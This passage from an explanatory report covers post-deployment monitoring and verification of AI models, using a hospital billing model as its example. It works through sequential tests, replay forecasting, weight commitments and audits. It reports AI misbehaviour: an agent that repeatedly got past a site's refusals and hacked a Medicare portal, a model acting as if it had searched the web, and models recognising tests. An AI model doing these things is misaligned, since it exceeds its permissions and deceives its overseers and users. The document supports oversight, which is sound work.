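All four checks test which model ran, not how accurate it is. If the supplier commits to a model that gets one billing code in ten wrong, a valid proof will confirm that this model produced each wrong code. The evidence for the 95% claim still comes from the fresh tests, and the identity check lets the hospital apply the test results to the model that handles its bills.

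## Testing live traffic after deployment

An identity check can confirm that the tested model codes every bill, but the test results stop applying when the hospital's records change, for instance because a burns unit opens. Bilar's fourth strategy is to keep testing on real users' requests while the system is in use.

Testing on live traffic removes the mismatch behind Srivastava's passive bound. If the evaluator draws the test items from actual use, a weakness is as common in the test as in use, so ε and δ are equal. The model also has no separate test to detect, as long as the hospital chooses which answers to grade after the model has given them.

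### From a request to an alarm

Suppose the hospital sends the model 10,000 records a day and can afford to grade 1% of the answers.

1. The hospital stores every record with the code that the model gave it.
2. At the end of the day, a lottery picks 100 of these records.
3. A senior coder codes each of the 100 without seeing the model's answer.
4. The hospital compares the two codes and updates a running statistic.
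5. If the statistic crosses a threshold, the hospital acts, for example by returning to the previous version or sending all bills to human coders.

Grading takes less than two hours a day at a minute per record. The coder works blind in step 3 because people tend to accept a plausible code they have already seen.

The parties should agree in advance on the threshold and the response to a breach, or they will argue about both once the results are bad. Konrad, Adam and colleagues (2026) argue in *The Open-Box Fallacy* that authorities should approve particular uses of an AI system and be able to withdraw approval. They want each deployment to have documented thresholds, a named decision-maker and a record of how long it takes to act after a breach.

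### Why daily checks need a sequential test

The supplier has claimed an error rate of at most 5%. Checking this claim every evening with an ordinary significance test on all the cases graded so far increases the chance of a false alarm. If the alarm is raised whenever a result would occur by chance less than 5% of the time, that 5% applies only to a single test. Armitage, McPherson and Rowe calculated in 1969 that with ten tests on accumulating data, the chance of at least one false alarm is about 19%. With 100 tests it is about 37%, and if the monitoring never ends, a false alarm is certain. Testing each day's cases separately is worse, with a chance of about 79% after 30 days.

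The sequential likelihood-ratio test, which Abraham Wald developed during the Second World War, avoids this problem. It compares the claimed error rate of 5% with a worse rate that the hospital wants to detect, here 10%. The statistic Λ starts at 1. Each wrong code multiplies it by 0.10/0.05 = 2, because a wrong code is twice as likely at the worse rate. Each right code multiplies it by 0.90/0.95, or about 0.947. The hospital raises the alarm when Λ reaches 1,000.

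To see why this threshold works, think of Λ as the money of a gambler who starts with one euro and bets against the supplier. If the true error rate is 5%, the average multiplier is

0.05 × 2 + 0.95 × (0.90/0.95) = 1.

The game is fair, so no rule for when to stop can raise the gambler's average final sum above one euro. Suppose the gambler stops on reaching 1,000 euros, and let q be the chance of ever getting there. The average final sum is at least 1,000q, so q is at most one in a thousand. Jean Ville proved the general result in 1939. The one-in-a-thousand limit holds however long the hospital monitors and however often it checks the results, and it also holds if the true error rate is below 5%.

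Now suppose the error rate rises to 10%. In logarithms, each wrong code adds 0.693 to the total and each right code subtracts 0.054, and the alarm is at ln(1,000) = 6.91. The average step is

0.1 × 0.693 − 0.9 × 0.054 = 0.0207,

so the total needs about 330 graded cases to reach the alarm. At 100 cases a day this takes just over three days. By then about 33,000 answers have gone out, and some 1,700 more of them are wrong than the supplier's claim allows.

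The same calculation gives the average delay for other error rates, if the hospital sets the test for the new rate in question:

| New error rate | Graded cases needed | Time | Answers sent | Wrong answers beyond the claimed 5% |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 6% | 7,000 | 70 days | 700,000 | 7,000 |
| 7% | 1,830 | 18 days | 183,000 | 3,700 |
| 10% | 330 | 3.3 days | 33,000 | 1,700 |
| 20% | 49 | Half a day | 4,900 | 740 |

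A small deterioration causes more wrong bills before the alarm than a large one, because it takes so much longer to detect.

The hospital doesn't know the new rate in advance, and a test tuned to the wrong rate may never raise the alarm. If the test is tuned to 10%, for example, the total drifts away from the threshold at any true rate below about 7.2%. The gambler can avoid this by splitting the first euro equally among four bets, one for each row of the table, and adding up the winnings. The false-alarm guarantee stays the same, and each detection takes at most about 20% longer.

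The table also assumes that the test starts when the error rate rises. If the model has already worked well for a month, 3,000 graded cases will have lowered the logarithm to about −50, and after a rise to 10% it would take 24 days to return to zero. E. S. Page's cumulative-sum method of 1954 avoids this delay by resetting the logarithm to zero whenever it becomes negative, so detection takes about three days no matter when the rise happens. However, the hospital loses the guarantee that covers all future time, and with these settings it should expect a false alarm roughly once every two years.

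### Harms too rare for a 1% sample

Suppose one answer in a million reveals a patient's name. *Fundamental Limits of Black-Box Safety Evaluation* notes that finding the first failure takes 1/ε random tests on average, where ε is the failure rate, so the hospital has to grade an average of a million answers to find one leak. If it grades 1% of its answers, 100 million go out in that time, and about 100 of them contain a name. A service with ten million requests a day would reach 100 million answers in ten days, but the hospital, at about 10,000 a day, would need 27 years.

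Uniform sampling is a poor way to find such harms. A program can search every reply for patients' names and would probably find the first leak the same day. For harms that no simple program recognises, another model can score every reply, and people can read the replies with the highest scores and a random sample of the rest. If the scoring model catches nine harms in ten, an average of 1.1 harms will have occurred by the time the first is found, instead of 100. To estimate the overall rate from this uneven sample, the hospital weights each harm it finds by one divided by the probability of picking that reply.

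The automatic check must also rarely flag harmless replies. If it flags one in a thousand of them, people will read about 1,000 false alarms for every real leak. The hospital would have to review ten replies a day, which is manageable, but the larger service would have to review 10,000.

### Limiting the harm before the alarm

Live testing provides no evidence before release, and some harms are irreversible. The hospital can correct 1,700 wrong bills, at some cost, but it cannot make people forget a name they have read. Live monitoring is even less suitable for the claim that a model *cannot* break into a network, because it could disprove the claim only by detecting a break-in.

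A *staged release* reduces the damage done before the alarm. The hospital first sends a random 1% of its records to the new model, keeps the old arrangement for the rest, and grades all 100 of the new model's answers each day. It still needs about 330 graded cases to detect an error rate of 10%, which takes just over three days. By then the new model has given only about 330 answers, with about 17 more errors than the claimed rate would produce. If there is no alarm, the hospital can raise the share to 10% and then to 100%. The early stages reveal little about rare harms because they include so few requests.

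A staged release also needs a way to withdraw an update quickly. Konrad and colleagues mention that OpenAI withdrew an update of its GPT-4o model in April 2025 after users had encountered its excessive flattery. A supplier can withdraw such an update within days, which limits further harm but does not undo the harm already done.

In *shadow running*, both models code every record, but the old model's codes go on the bills and the new model's go only into a file. Coders then grade a sample of the records on which the two disagree. This exposes no patient or insurer to the new model's mistakes. It roughly doubles the computing required while the test runs, and it works less well when an answer influences the next request. In a conversation, the user responds to the old model's reply, so the test doesn't show how the conversation would have continued from the new model's reply. An agent that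 sends emails or changes files can't be tested this way unless someone simulates the results of its actions.

### Replaying past traffic before release

A developer can also estimate live behaviour without waiting for new requests. *Predicting LLM Safety Before Release by Simulating Deployment* (Williams, Sheahan and colleagues, 2026) describes OpenAI's method. OpenAI takes a random sample of recent ChatGPT conversations with identifying details removed, cuts each one off after a user's message, and has the unreleased model write the next reply. A second model grades the replies for 20 kinds of misbehaviour, such as deceiving the user about tool use. The share of bad replies is the forecast for the released model. OpenAI points out that the developer can check the forecast by repeating the measurement on real traffic after release.

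Williams and colleagues applied this to four releases in the GPT-5 series, using about 1.3 million conversations from August 2025 to March 2026. For the latest release, GPT-5.4, they fixed the forecasts before looking at the outcomes. They also compared the replay with an older evaluation that uses deliberately difficult prompts. When the frequency of a misbehaviour changed by a factor of at least 1.5, the replay predicted the direction of the change 92% of the time, compared with 54% for the difficult prompts.

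For GPT-5.4, however, the replay was only about as accurate overall as assuming that each misbehaviour would be as common as in the previous model. The replay was more accurate in 11 of the 20 categories, including 8 of the 11 whose frequency changed by a factor of at least 1.5. Developers most need to know about these larger changes, but they can't tell in advance which categories will have them.

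The largest error was in forecasting how often GPT-5.4 would use its web browser as a calculator while behaving as if it had searched the web, a behavior that first appeared in GPT-5.1. The replay predicted 1.7 cases per 100,000 replies, but the rate in use was 35.2, or 21 times as high. Williams and colleagues attribute most of their large errors to differences between the replay software and the real service. They estimate that with a perfect copy of the service, no forecast would have been wrong by more than a factor of about 2.5. This is encouraging because engineers can improve the software, whereas they cannot control what users ask.

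Models are also much worse at telling replayed conversations from real use than at recognising ordinary tests. When given finished transcripts, GPT-5.2 labelled at least 98.9% of those from standard evaluations as tests, compared with 5.4% of real conversations. The share for replayed conversations was within a factor of 2.6 of the share for real ones.

Tools make a faithful replay harder. An unreleased agent can't act on live systems during a safety test, so Williams and colleagues had another model simulate the tools' responses. They tried this on about 120,000 coding sessions by OpenAI staff. When the simulating model had access to the original session, the code files, past tool responses and read-only network services, a judge model shown a real and a simulated session mistook the simulated one for the real one about half the time. Without these aids, it did so in only 11.6% of pairs.

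Williams and colleagues acknowledge that replaying one million conversations is unlikely to reveal a harmful failure that occurs once in ten million. Replaying also can't reveal failures that arise only when a new model has abilities or tools that weren't available to past users, because nobody has yet made the relevant requests.

The hospital could replay last month's 300,000 records through a proposed update in one night. Each record stands alone, so there is no conversation to reconstruct, and coders have already graded about 3,000 of them. The supplier must not have seen those records, since otherwise the replay is just another test it knows in advance.

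### When the right answer is late, missing or wrong

A senior coder can grade a billing code on the same day, but in other settings the right answer comes late or never. If the hospital relied on insurers to reject wrong codes, and they took 30 days, a model that deteriorated would give another 300,000 answers before the first relevant grade came back. Those grades would also be biased, because an insurer is more likely to dispute a code that costs it too much than one that costs it too little. For a model that recommends treatments, nobody learns how the patient would have done on a different treatment.

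Until the grades arrive, the hospital can monitor the model's answers. *A Distributional Framework for Behavioral Characterization and Risk Management* (2026) proposes storing the distribution of a model's responses and measuring how far later responses depart from that original distribution or from the previous period's. If the share of bills with the most expensive codes rises from 4% to 7% in a week, someone should investigate. Comparing only with the previous week could miss a slow drift, so the hospital should also keep the original distribution. This method doesn't require knowing the right answers, but it can't show whether the answers changed because the model got worse or because of a flu epidemic. It also misses a model that begins to confuse patients with one another while using each code as often as before.

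Even a good grader's mistakes can cause a false alarm in the sequential test. Suppose the coder catches 90% of the model's wrong codes but also marks 4% of its right codes as wrong. A model with a true error rate of 5% then appears to have a rate of 8.3%. The test set to distinguish 5% from 10% would raise the alarm after about nine days, although the supplier has kept the promise. The hospital can measure the coder's error rates on records whose correct codes several experts have agreed on, then adjust the test to compare apparent rates of 8.3% and 12.6%. The adjusted test takes about 650 graded cases to detect a true rise to 10%, instead of 330.

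Even when an alarm is correct, the hospital doesn't know why the error rate rose. The supplier may have changed the model, or the records may have become harder because the burns unit opened. The hospital should act either way, but it can blame the supplier only in the first case. To find out, it can keep a secret set of graded records and rerun the model on them. If the score is unchanged, the incoming records have probably changed. Such changes can be large. Williams and colleagues found that the rate of a misbehaviour often varied more from week to week while one model was in use than between successive models, though OpenAI also changed the models' instructions during those periods.

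### Probing the model's internal state

An evaluator with access to the model's internal computations can sometimes learn about live traffic without grading it. *Fundamental Limits of Black-Box Safety Evaluation* analyses how well a probe for the hidden switch can do this. Let α₀ be the probability that the probe is right when the switch is off, and α₁ the same probability when the switch is on. The probe's quality is γ = α₀ + α₁ − 1, which is 0 for guessing and 1 for a perfect probe. If the probe is right 75% of the time in both cases, γ is 0.5.

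The evaluator runs the probe on m requests from real use and corrects the result for the probe's known error rates, which gives an estimate of how often the switch is on. Another m test items, which someone has to grade, provide the average loss with the switch on and with it off. Combining these figures gives the deployment risk. According to the theorem, the estimate is within ε_R of the truth with probability at least 1 − η if

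m ≥ (18 / (γ²ε_R²)) · ln(12/η).

For γ = 0.5, a tolerance of 0.1 and a failure probability of 0.05, the first factor is 7,200 and the logarithm is 5.48. The evaluator therefore needs about 39,000 requests from real use and the same number of graded test items. Halving the tolerance would quadruple both numbers. The formula doesn't give the figure of 3,600 that has appeared online for the same values.

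This is a large sample for an accuracy of only ten percentage points. If the hospital can grade answers from real use, 185 of them are enough for the same accuracy and confidence by Hoeffding's inequality, without a probe. The theorem is therefore relevant mainly where nobody can grade live answers, for instance because of privacy, and the evaluator has to grade test items instead.

The published proof also has an error. Its formula for correcting the average losses omits a division by how often the switch is on. At the burns unit, the switch is on for 20% of records and the model gets 20% of codes wrong. Using this formula and a probe with γ = 0.5, the evaluator would get an estimate of about 6%, however many of the unit's records they used. A corrected formula exists, but if the switch is rarely on in the tests, it divides by a very small number and the evaluator needs many more graded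 items. For example, only about four of 39,000 records from the national sample would concern severe burns.

### Who holds the logs

The hospital has a complete record of requests and answers because it sends the requests itself. A regulator usually has to rely on the supplier's logs, and a dishonest supplier could remove the bad answers before anyone draws a sample.

Even an honest supplier may be unable to share its logs. OpenAI explains that real conversations are private, so outside evaluators generally cannot see the most informative evidence about how models behave. Privacy also restricts what the supplier can study. Williams and colleagues used only conversations from people who had allowed it and excluded temporary chats and business customers, so their forecasts may not hold for the users they left out.

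Forecasts can also be based on WildChat, a public collection of conversations from 2023 and 2024 whose participants agreed to publication. These forecasts were wrong by a factor of 2.44 on average, compared with 1.75 for those based on recent private data. An outside researcher could therefore use WildChat for a rough estimate, at least for chatbots. For a more precise estimate, an independent auditor could randomly sample conversations inside the supplier's own systems, grade them there and take away only the totals. The auditor would still need evidence that the logs are complete, such as a comparison with copies that some users have kept.

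#### The Medicare portal

Evidence can remain in a supplier's logs for a long time before anyone finds it, as an incident in June 2026 shows. An OpenAI agent researching medical spending gained access to non-public files on a government website with statistics about Medicare, Australia's public health insurance. Tom's Hardware's *Australian PM says OpenAI took 84 days to email agency* reports that the work was an internal evaluation, so no customer was involved, but the website was real. After the site repeatedly refused its requests, the agent found a way to make the server carry out its instructions, read parts of program files and settings, and created a small test file.

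The government's systems did not detect the hack. Prime Minister Anthony Albanese said an investigation would examine why, according to Cyprus Mail's *OpenAI agent hacks Australian government health portal* (2026). OpenAI did not notice at the time either. It began a wide review of its models' activity only after its agents attacked the software platform Hugging Face in July, according to Information Age's *OpenAI agent hacks Medicare web portal*.

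Information Age's *Inside OpenAI's Medicare breach* reconstructs the dates from emails that a minister released to parliament. The breach happened on 19 June, Australian time. OpenAI's security team had recorded it by 12 August, 54 days later, after a review of billions of evaluation and training runs. On 10 September the company emailed a public inbox that government staff checked once a day. The prime minister's office heard of the incident nine days later.

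A random 1% sample of the runs would have had a 99% chance of missing this one. OpenAI found it by going through the logs afterwards, but stopping it would have required a check while the agent was running. A program that looked for repeated attempts to get past a refusal could probably have flagged it within minutes. OpenAI says its own review found no evidence that the agent had read patients' records, and the Australian government has started a separate forensic investigation.

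### On-road emissions tests as a precedent

Regulators have already dealt with a carmaker that designed its product to detect when it was being tested. Volkswagen's diesel cars met American limits on nitrogen oxides in the laboratory, where a car runs on rollers through a fixed schedule of speeds. The engine software detected this schedule from signs such as steering wheel position and the length of the drive. On the road, it reduced the emission controls.

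Researchers at West Virginia University found the discrepancy by putting portable measuring equipment in cars and driving them in ordinary traffic. They reported in 2014 that one Volkswagen emitted 15 to 35 times the permitted amount of nitrogen oxides on the road and another emitted 5 to 20 times, although both had passed in the laboratory. In September 2015 the US Environmental Protection Agency accused the company of using illegal software in about 482,000 cars sold since 2008. Volkswagen later said that about 11 million cars worldwide contained such software.

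The European Union, which had been preparing on-road tests before the scandal, made them binding for new car types from September 2017. At first a diesel car could emit up to 168 milligrams of nitrogen oxides per kilometre on the road, 2.1 times the laboratory limit of 80. From 2020 that multiple fell to 1.5. Since September 2020, EU countries have also had to check cars already on the market, with at least one test for every 40,000 new registrations.

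Such a small number of tests can be enough because every car of a given type runs the same software, and Volkswagen's fault appeared on almost every drive. The same tests would not find a fault that occurs on one drive in a million. Emissions are also easier to grade than a language model's answers because an instrument measures them directly. The hospital has one advantage over the car testers, which is that it chooses its sample after the model has answered. Car testers have to attach their equipment before the drive, so software could in principle detect it.

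The West Virginia researchers also didn't need Volkswagen's permission, because anyone can obtain a car and drive it. Outsiders can buy access to most AI services and send their own requests, but their requests are not a sample of what other customers ask.

### What the law requires

Konrad and colleagues cite post-market monitoring as one of the EU AI Act's duties for high-risk systems. Once these rules take effect, a provider will have to follow a written plan for collecting and analysing data on a system's performance throughout its life. It will also have to report a serious incident within 15 days of learning of it, and sooner if someone has died. OpenAI notified Australia at least 29 days after recording the Medicare breach, though the Act would not have covered that case.

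The Act does not prescribe a sampling rate, a statistical test or an alarm threshold. A provider who grades ten answers a month could have a written plan, as could one who grades 100 a day, but the slower provider would need almost three years to collect the 330 graded answers required to detect a rise in the error rate from 5% to 10%. A billing model would probably not count as high-risk anyway, so the hospital should put the sampling rate and alarm threshold in its contract.

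Konrad and colleagues cite a review of documents on AI medical devices approved by the US Food and Drug Administration. Only 9.0% of the documents included a prospective study of how the device performed after it went on sale. Some manufacturers may monitor their devices without mentioning it in these documents, but a hospital that reads only them will usually find no such study.

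## The four strategies applied to the same claims

The evidence a hospital should ask for when it writes its own contract depends on the claim. Suppose the supplier of the billing model claims that at least 95% of its codes are correct, that it never reveals a patient's name, and that it will still perform as certified after a year. The table shows how Bilar's four strategies apply to each claim. "Commitment" includes the fresh tests that follow it, because a hash alone supports none of the claims.

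| Claim | Strategy | Does it support the claim? | Under which assumption | What defeats it |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| At least 95% correct | Restricted class | Yes, even with a published test | The class is small and the test is a random draw from D | A class as rich as a language model's |
| | No PRFs in the class | Adds nothing | None; fresh tests work without it | A builder can memorise a known test without a PRF |
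| | Commitment | Yes, for any class | The committed model answers the tests and the real requests | Leaked tests, unrecorded attempts, a switch of model |
| | Live testing | Yes, but only after deployment | The sample is random and the graders are reliable | Incomplete logs |
| Never reveals a name | Restricted class | Yes, with a proof for every input | Someone can write the property down, and the proven program is the one in use | A leak that the written property leaves out |
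| | No PRFs in the class | No | None would be enough | A single bad input, which needs no PRF |
| | Commitment | No; it only limits the average rate | Users' requests resemble the tests | One carefully written request |
| | Live testing | No; it can only disprove the claim | Someone or something recognises the leak | The harm comes before the alarm |
| Performs as certified after a year | Restricted class | For proven properties, yes; for rates, only while D stays the same | Nobody changes the configuration | New kinds of patient, for rates |
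| | No PRFs in the class | No | None would be enough | Any change in the model or the records |
| | Commitment | In part; an identity check can show that the model is the same | The commitment covers the whole configuration | New records, or any update |
| | Live testing | Yes, for current records | Grades arrive quickly | A decline too small to detect in time |

The claim about names is the strictest of the three, but it is the easiest for the hospital to support. The hospital needs only the output filter, which blocks every reply not on the official list of billing codes and can run on the hospital's own computers. A proof that covers every input also still holds when the mix of patients changes, for example when the burns unit opens, whereas a measured rate of 95% may no longer be accurate.

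Few properties are so easy to write down. No program can check "Never bills for a treatment that the patient did not receive" from the reply alone, because it depends on what happened on the ward. For a claim like this, the hospital has to settle for a limit on how often the system breaks the rule. Bukkapatnam and Karuturi, in *When Can We Conclude a Dangerous Capability is Absent?*, treat claims that a capability is absent as a one-sided statistical test against a threshold rate. The hospital has to choose a threshold at which it could accept the harm.

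A model can still match its commitment when the claim about the following year is false. Suppose a new edition of the official code list comes out and the committed model goes on using the old codes. The model will pass every identity check, while an update to correct the codes would change the hash. The contract should therefore define "as certified". The hospital can rerun a stored secret sample if the term means the same rate on last year's mix of records, but it has to grade new answers if the term means the same rate on current records.

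Unchanged weights are even weaker evidence that a system *cannot* do something, since better tools can give it new abilities. Goemans, Altman and colleagues (2026) argue in *Comprehensive AI governance requires addressing non-model capability gains* that progress increasingly comes from improvements outside the base model.

The assumption about PRFs supports none of the claims. A supplier can't establish it for a language model by handing over a file or passing a test, and accepting it gives a buyer no reason to act differently.

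### How the strategies combine

Suppose an evaluator holds the committed weights and runs 5,757 fresh tests on them, and the results support a rate of at least 93%. The evaluator later re-runs 300 of the answers the hospital received and finds no substitute. Suppose also that a re-run always exposes a substitute, and that the records in use differ from the test records by a total variation distance of at most 0.03.

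If the supplier substituted no more than 1% of the answers, the rate falls by at most one percentage point. The difference in records can lower it by up to three more, so the hospital can expect at least 89% of its codes to be correct.

The losses in accuracy add up. If the true rate is below 89%, either the committed model was below 93% or the supplier substituted more than 1% of the answers. A model below 93% passes the tests at most 1% of the time, and a supplier who substitutes more than 1% escapes the re-runs at most 5% of the time. These chances of error do not add up, because the supplier has to get past both checks, so the chance of success is at most about 5%.

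The figure of 0.03 is the weakest part of this argument because the hospital has to assume it. Live testing measures it instead. A hospital that grades 100 answers a day collects 5,757 grades in 58 days, so it repeats the original test about six times a year without extra work.

Live testing also works better with a weight commitment. When the error rate rises, an identity check on the graded answers can show whether the supplier changed the model. If the committed model wrote them, the supplier has kept its promise not to change the model, and the hospital should check its own records for the cause.

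Some of the strategies conflict when combined. The short explanations that make identity checks more effective are free text, so they may contain a patient's name, which the output filter blocks. The hospital can keep both safeguards if it sends the code through the filter to the insurer and stores the explanation where only the evaluator can read it. The claim about names then covers the bills but not the stored explanations.

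Good evidence also helps little if no decision depends on it. Sun and colleagues call a workflow closed if each guarantee it needs remains available to the later decisions that rely on it. They looked at 12 systems and standards for trade between AI agents, several of which hold or release payments. Seven supported the requirement that accepted work meets the agreed conditions, but only with restrictions or extra assumptions, and the other five didn't support it at all. In some workflows, valid evidence existed but the payment step didn't use it. The hospital could make the same mistake by running identity checks every week under a contract that obliges it to pay regardless of the results.

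### Disclosure, cost and trust

The strategies also differ in how much they ask of each party.

| Strategy | What the supplier has to do | What the supplier discloses | Who bears the main cost | Whom or what the buyer has to trust |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Restricted class with proof | Build within the class, or accept a filter on the output | Architecture and weights to the evaluator; nothing for a filter that the buyer runs | The supplier and users, through lost accuracy | The verifying software |
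| Assumption about PRFs | Nothing | Nothing | Nobody | An unproven conjecture |
| Commitment and fresh tests | Publish a hash and keep the configuration fixed | The hash, and often the weights to whoever checks identity | Whoever pays the graders | The evaluator who draws and guards the tests |
| Live testing | Allow sampling and be able to withdraw an update | Requests and answers, unless the buyer already has them | The buyer, through grading and the harm before an alarm | The graders and whoever keeps the logs |

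Disclosure is difficult because each side needs information that the other wants to keep private. Bucknall, Trager and Osborne (2025) call this a *mutual privacy problem* in *Ensuring mutual privacy is necessary for effective external evaluation*. Suppliers want to protect their weights, architecture, training data and safeguards. They may even want to hide which version is under test, because a version that sells well may do badly in an audit. Evaluators need some of this information and want to protect their own test items and methods. Suppliers also want assurance that evaluators stay within agreed limits, but watching them closely enough to be sure could expose the tests.

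Most outside evaluations run on the supplier's own servers, where the supplier could record every question. Some suppliers offer not to keep the data, but Bucknall and colleagues doubt that an evaluator could verify this. They note that OpenAI's o3 model was tested on only a "semi-private" set of items from ARC-AGI, a reasoning benchmark, for this reason. They also point out that an AI developer could cheat more easily than Volkswagen, which needed software to detect an emissions test, because the developer usually knows when a test is taking place and still controls the system.

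Bucknall and colleagues suggest identifying the version by an arbitrary label that reveals nothing about the model. A weight commitment is better, because a supplier could reuse the label for a different model but could not find different weights with the same hash.

A commitment also limits the harm from leaked test questions. If the supplier sees the questions only after fixing the model, the leak does not affect that model's result, provided that an identity check also covers the test session. Without that check, the supplier could have a better model answer the questions. The evaluator still needs new questions for the next version, which are easy to get for a hospital with a steady supply of new patients but hard for a laboratory that spent a year writing difficult biology problems.

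*A Framework for Cryptographic Verifiability of End-to-End AI Pipelines* (2025) explains that a supplier can disclose more to some parties than to others, by opening a commitment for a regulator and giving users only proofs that their answers are consistent with it. These proofs can still leak the weights. In *Sable*, each proof reveals a few more values derived from the weights, and about 19,000 proofs are enough to recover all the weights. A hospital that received a proof with each of its 10,000 daily requests would have enough within two days. The developers therefore intend the system for models whose weights are already public. If the weights are secret, the party that the buyer distrusts also computes the commitment. It could commit to numbers outside the permitted range, and the proof of soundness would no longer apply. A one-time check of the range would solve this, but the developers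 have not built it.

Bucknall and colleagues discuss other ways to protect both sides. A neutral intermediary could see everything and tell each party only what it needs, but suppliers would have to give up some control. Protected hardware could run secret tests on a secret model. An early demonstration did this for a benchmark, though the evaluator still learnt the model's architecture. *Securing External Deeper-than-black-box GPAI Evaluations* (Tlaie and Farrell, 2025) describes an intermediate level of access that lets evaluators run any process on the model without being able to copy its weights. This would be enough to run a verifier or a probe.

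Secrecy may make evaluations of dangerous capabilities worse, because an evaluator who handles a model clumsily will underestimate it. Bucknall and colleagues quote Anthropic staff who, after an audit by the group now called METR, thought they could have helped it find more concerning behaviour if they had known its approach. Bucknall and colleagues reply that deeper access and more information would give evaluators many of the same benefits while preserving their independence. The problem matters little for billing, because the hospital knows its own records better than the supplier does.

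Who pays for the grading affects the result as well as the budget. Grading 5,757 answers at a minute each takes about 96 hours. If the supplier pays for each attempt, a supplier whose model is right 95.7% of the time will nearly always pay only once. A supplier whose model is right less than 93% of the time has at most a 1% chance of passing each attempt, so it would need at least 100 attempts on average, or 9,600 hours of grading. If the hospital pays, trying again costs the supplier almost nothing. But a supplier that pays the evaluator may also choose a lenient one. It would be better for the supplier to pay and for someone else, such as an association of hospitals, to choose the evaluator.

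### The attester as a notary

A small hospital can hardly spend 96 hours grading each supplier. An independent attester could do the work once for many hospitals, but then the hospitals have to trust the attester. *Capability Advertisement as a Market for Lemons* proposes that the attester act like a notary and sign a record of which test it ran, with which random seed and with what results, rather than simply vouch for the model. Anyone can then repeat the test. All records go into a public log that nobody can alter later. The log is modeled on Certificate Transparency, a system of public logs that exposes improperly issued website certificates.

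Attesters can also deposit a bond, which goes to a harmed buyer if a repeated test shows that the result was inflated. Attestations expire after a set time, or immediately if the supplier changes the model. Buyers compare the attester's figures with their own experience, and can always send their own challenges whose answers they already know. If an attester is corrupt, buyers can go back to testing suppliers themselves, which is less efficient.

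The paper's economic argument is that honest and dishonest suppliers become distinguishable when keeping up a false claim costs more than the supplier gains by making it. In the paper's simulation, which uses invented numbers and no actual language model, overclaiming collapses at exactly that point.

The condition fails for the notary's example, a public benchmark, because a supplier can pass more cheaply by memorising the answers than by building a good model. Anyone who repeats the test will get the same excellent score, so repeatability protects buyers from an attester who lies about the score but not from a supplier who cheated to get it.

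A weight commitment followed by fresh tests can repair this. After the test, the attester publishes the items with the transcript, and anyone with access to the committed model can repeat the test. The paper concedes that a log reveals fabricated results but not a biased choice of tests, and a public lottery would also help with that weakness.

Patient records don't fit this scheme, because the attester isn't allowed to publish them. The paper acknowledges that the trust problem returns when tests are private. A second attester could repeat the test under a duty of confidentiality. This would make fraud harder, but the hospital would still have to trust that the two attesters are independent.

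### Bilar's advice to buyers and regulators

According to its online summary, Bilar's position paper recommends that buyers who use a model over the internet demand weight commitments and monitoring. It also recommends that regulators require restricted model classes for high-risk uses and, where safety is critical, ban architectures that can compute pseudorandom functions.

The advice to buyers is largely sound, because a commitment supplies evidence before deployment and monitoring keeps it current. But a buyer also needs fresh tests and an identity check to make the commitment's hash useful, and an agreed response to bad results to make the monitoring grades useful. Neither the commitment nor monitoring supports a claim about every input, so the hospital would still need its output filter.

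Buyers may also be unable to make demands. Bucknall and colleagues observe that evaluators have little bargaining power while evaluation is voluntary, because the supplier can refuse. A paying customer is in a stronger position, but a single hospital is a very small customer for a large AI company. Monitoring is more realistic for such a hospital, because it already has its own requests and the system's answers, and it doesn't need the supplier's permission to grade them.

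Requiring a restricted class of models makes sense for high-risk uses where a simple rule loses little accuracy, as with COMPAS. With images or free text, a less accurate model may cause more harm than the hidden failures the restriction was meant to prevent. The restriction by itself is also not evidence for a capability claim. A simple scorecard can be wrong most of the time, so someone still has to test it or prove something about it.

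Regulators could often get more by restricting what a system may output or do, for example by requiring a short program that limits a drug pump's dose. This works only for harms that someone can specify in advance.

The case for the proposed ban on PRF-capable architectures is much weaker. The ban would exclude nearly every system that can write out its reasoning or run code. If it applied to the whole configuration, it would also exclude ordinary encrypted connections. It would still permit a tiny model that fails on one chosen input.

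### What laws and pledges ask for in late 2026

The EU has the strongest powers of access. According to the European Commission's *Article 92* page on the AI Act, the EU's AI Office may evaluate a general-purpose AI model to check compliance when other information is insufficient, or to investigate systemic risks. The office can appoint independent experts and request access to the model through the supplier's interface or by other means, including source code.

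Under the European Commission's *Commission Implementing Regulation (EU) 2026/1755* (2026), access can include the weights, the machines that host the model, and the ability to inspect and change the system's state while it runs. The Commission can also require the supplier to switch off logging that would track the evaluation, which addresses one of Bucknall and colleagues' main complaints. When choosing experts, it must consider their contracts with suppliers over at least the previous 12 months. The regulation took effect on 10 August 2026, according to the Future of Life Institute's *Evaluations and Proceedings Implementing Act* page.

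Neither text requires a weight commitment before testing. A supplier has time between receiving a request and providing access, so it could prepare a special version. Access to the hosting machines would let evaluators compare that version with the one in use. The regulation also lets the Commission set conditions for access in each request, which seems to allow it to require a hash on the first day. But these powers concern general-purpose models and would not help a hospital with a dispute about a billing product.

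Illinois took a different approach with Senate Bill 315, which its governor signed in July 2026. *Illinois Enacts AI Safety Law* (Levi, Ridgway and colleagues, 2026) describes it as going further than the laws in California and New York because developers must hire an independent third party to audit their compliance every year. The duty starts in 2028 and applies to developers that build the most advanced models and had more than $500 million in revenue the previous year, according to Latham & Watkins' *Illinois Joins Growing State Level Effort to Regulate Frontier AI* (2026). Penalties reach $1 million for a first violation and $3 million for later ones.

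The auditor checks whether the developer complies with the act, for example by following its published framework for catastrophic risks. This is different from checking whether a particular model has a claimed success rate. The bill summary on LegiScan's *IL SB0315* (2026) page lists rules on access, reporting, retention and publication for the audits, but no weight commitment. A summary can omit one, so an auditor should check the statute.

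Anthropic and OpenAI have also pledged to admit embedded evaluators, meaning outsiders who work inside the company. In 2025, Tlaie and Farrell still described on-site evaluation as the preferred format but said it was not currently feasible. An evaluator's presence does not by itself establish that the tested model is the one customers later use. The evaluator could check this by hashing the weights before the tests and again at release, but would need permission to publish a mismatch.
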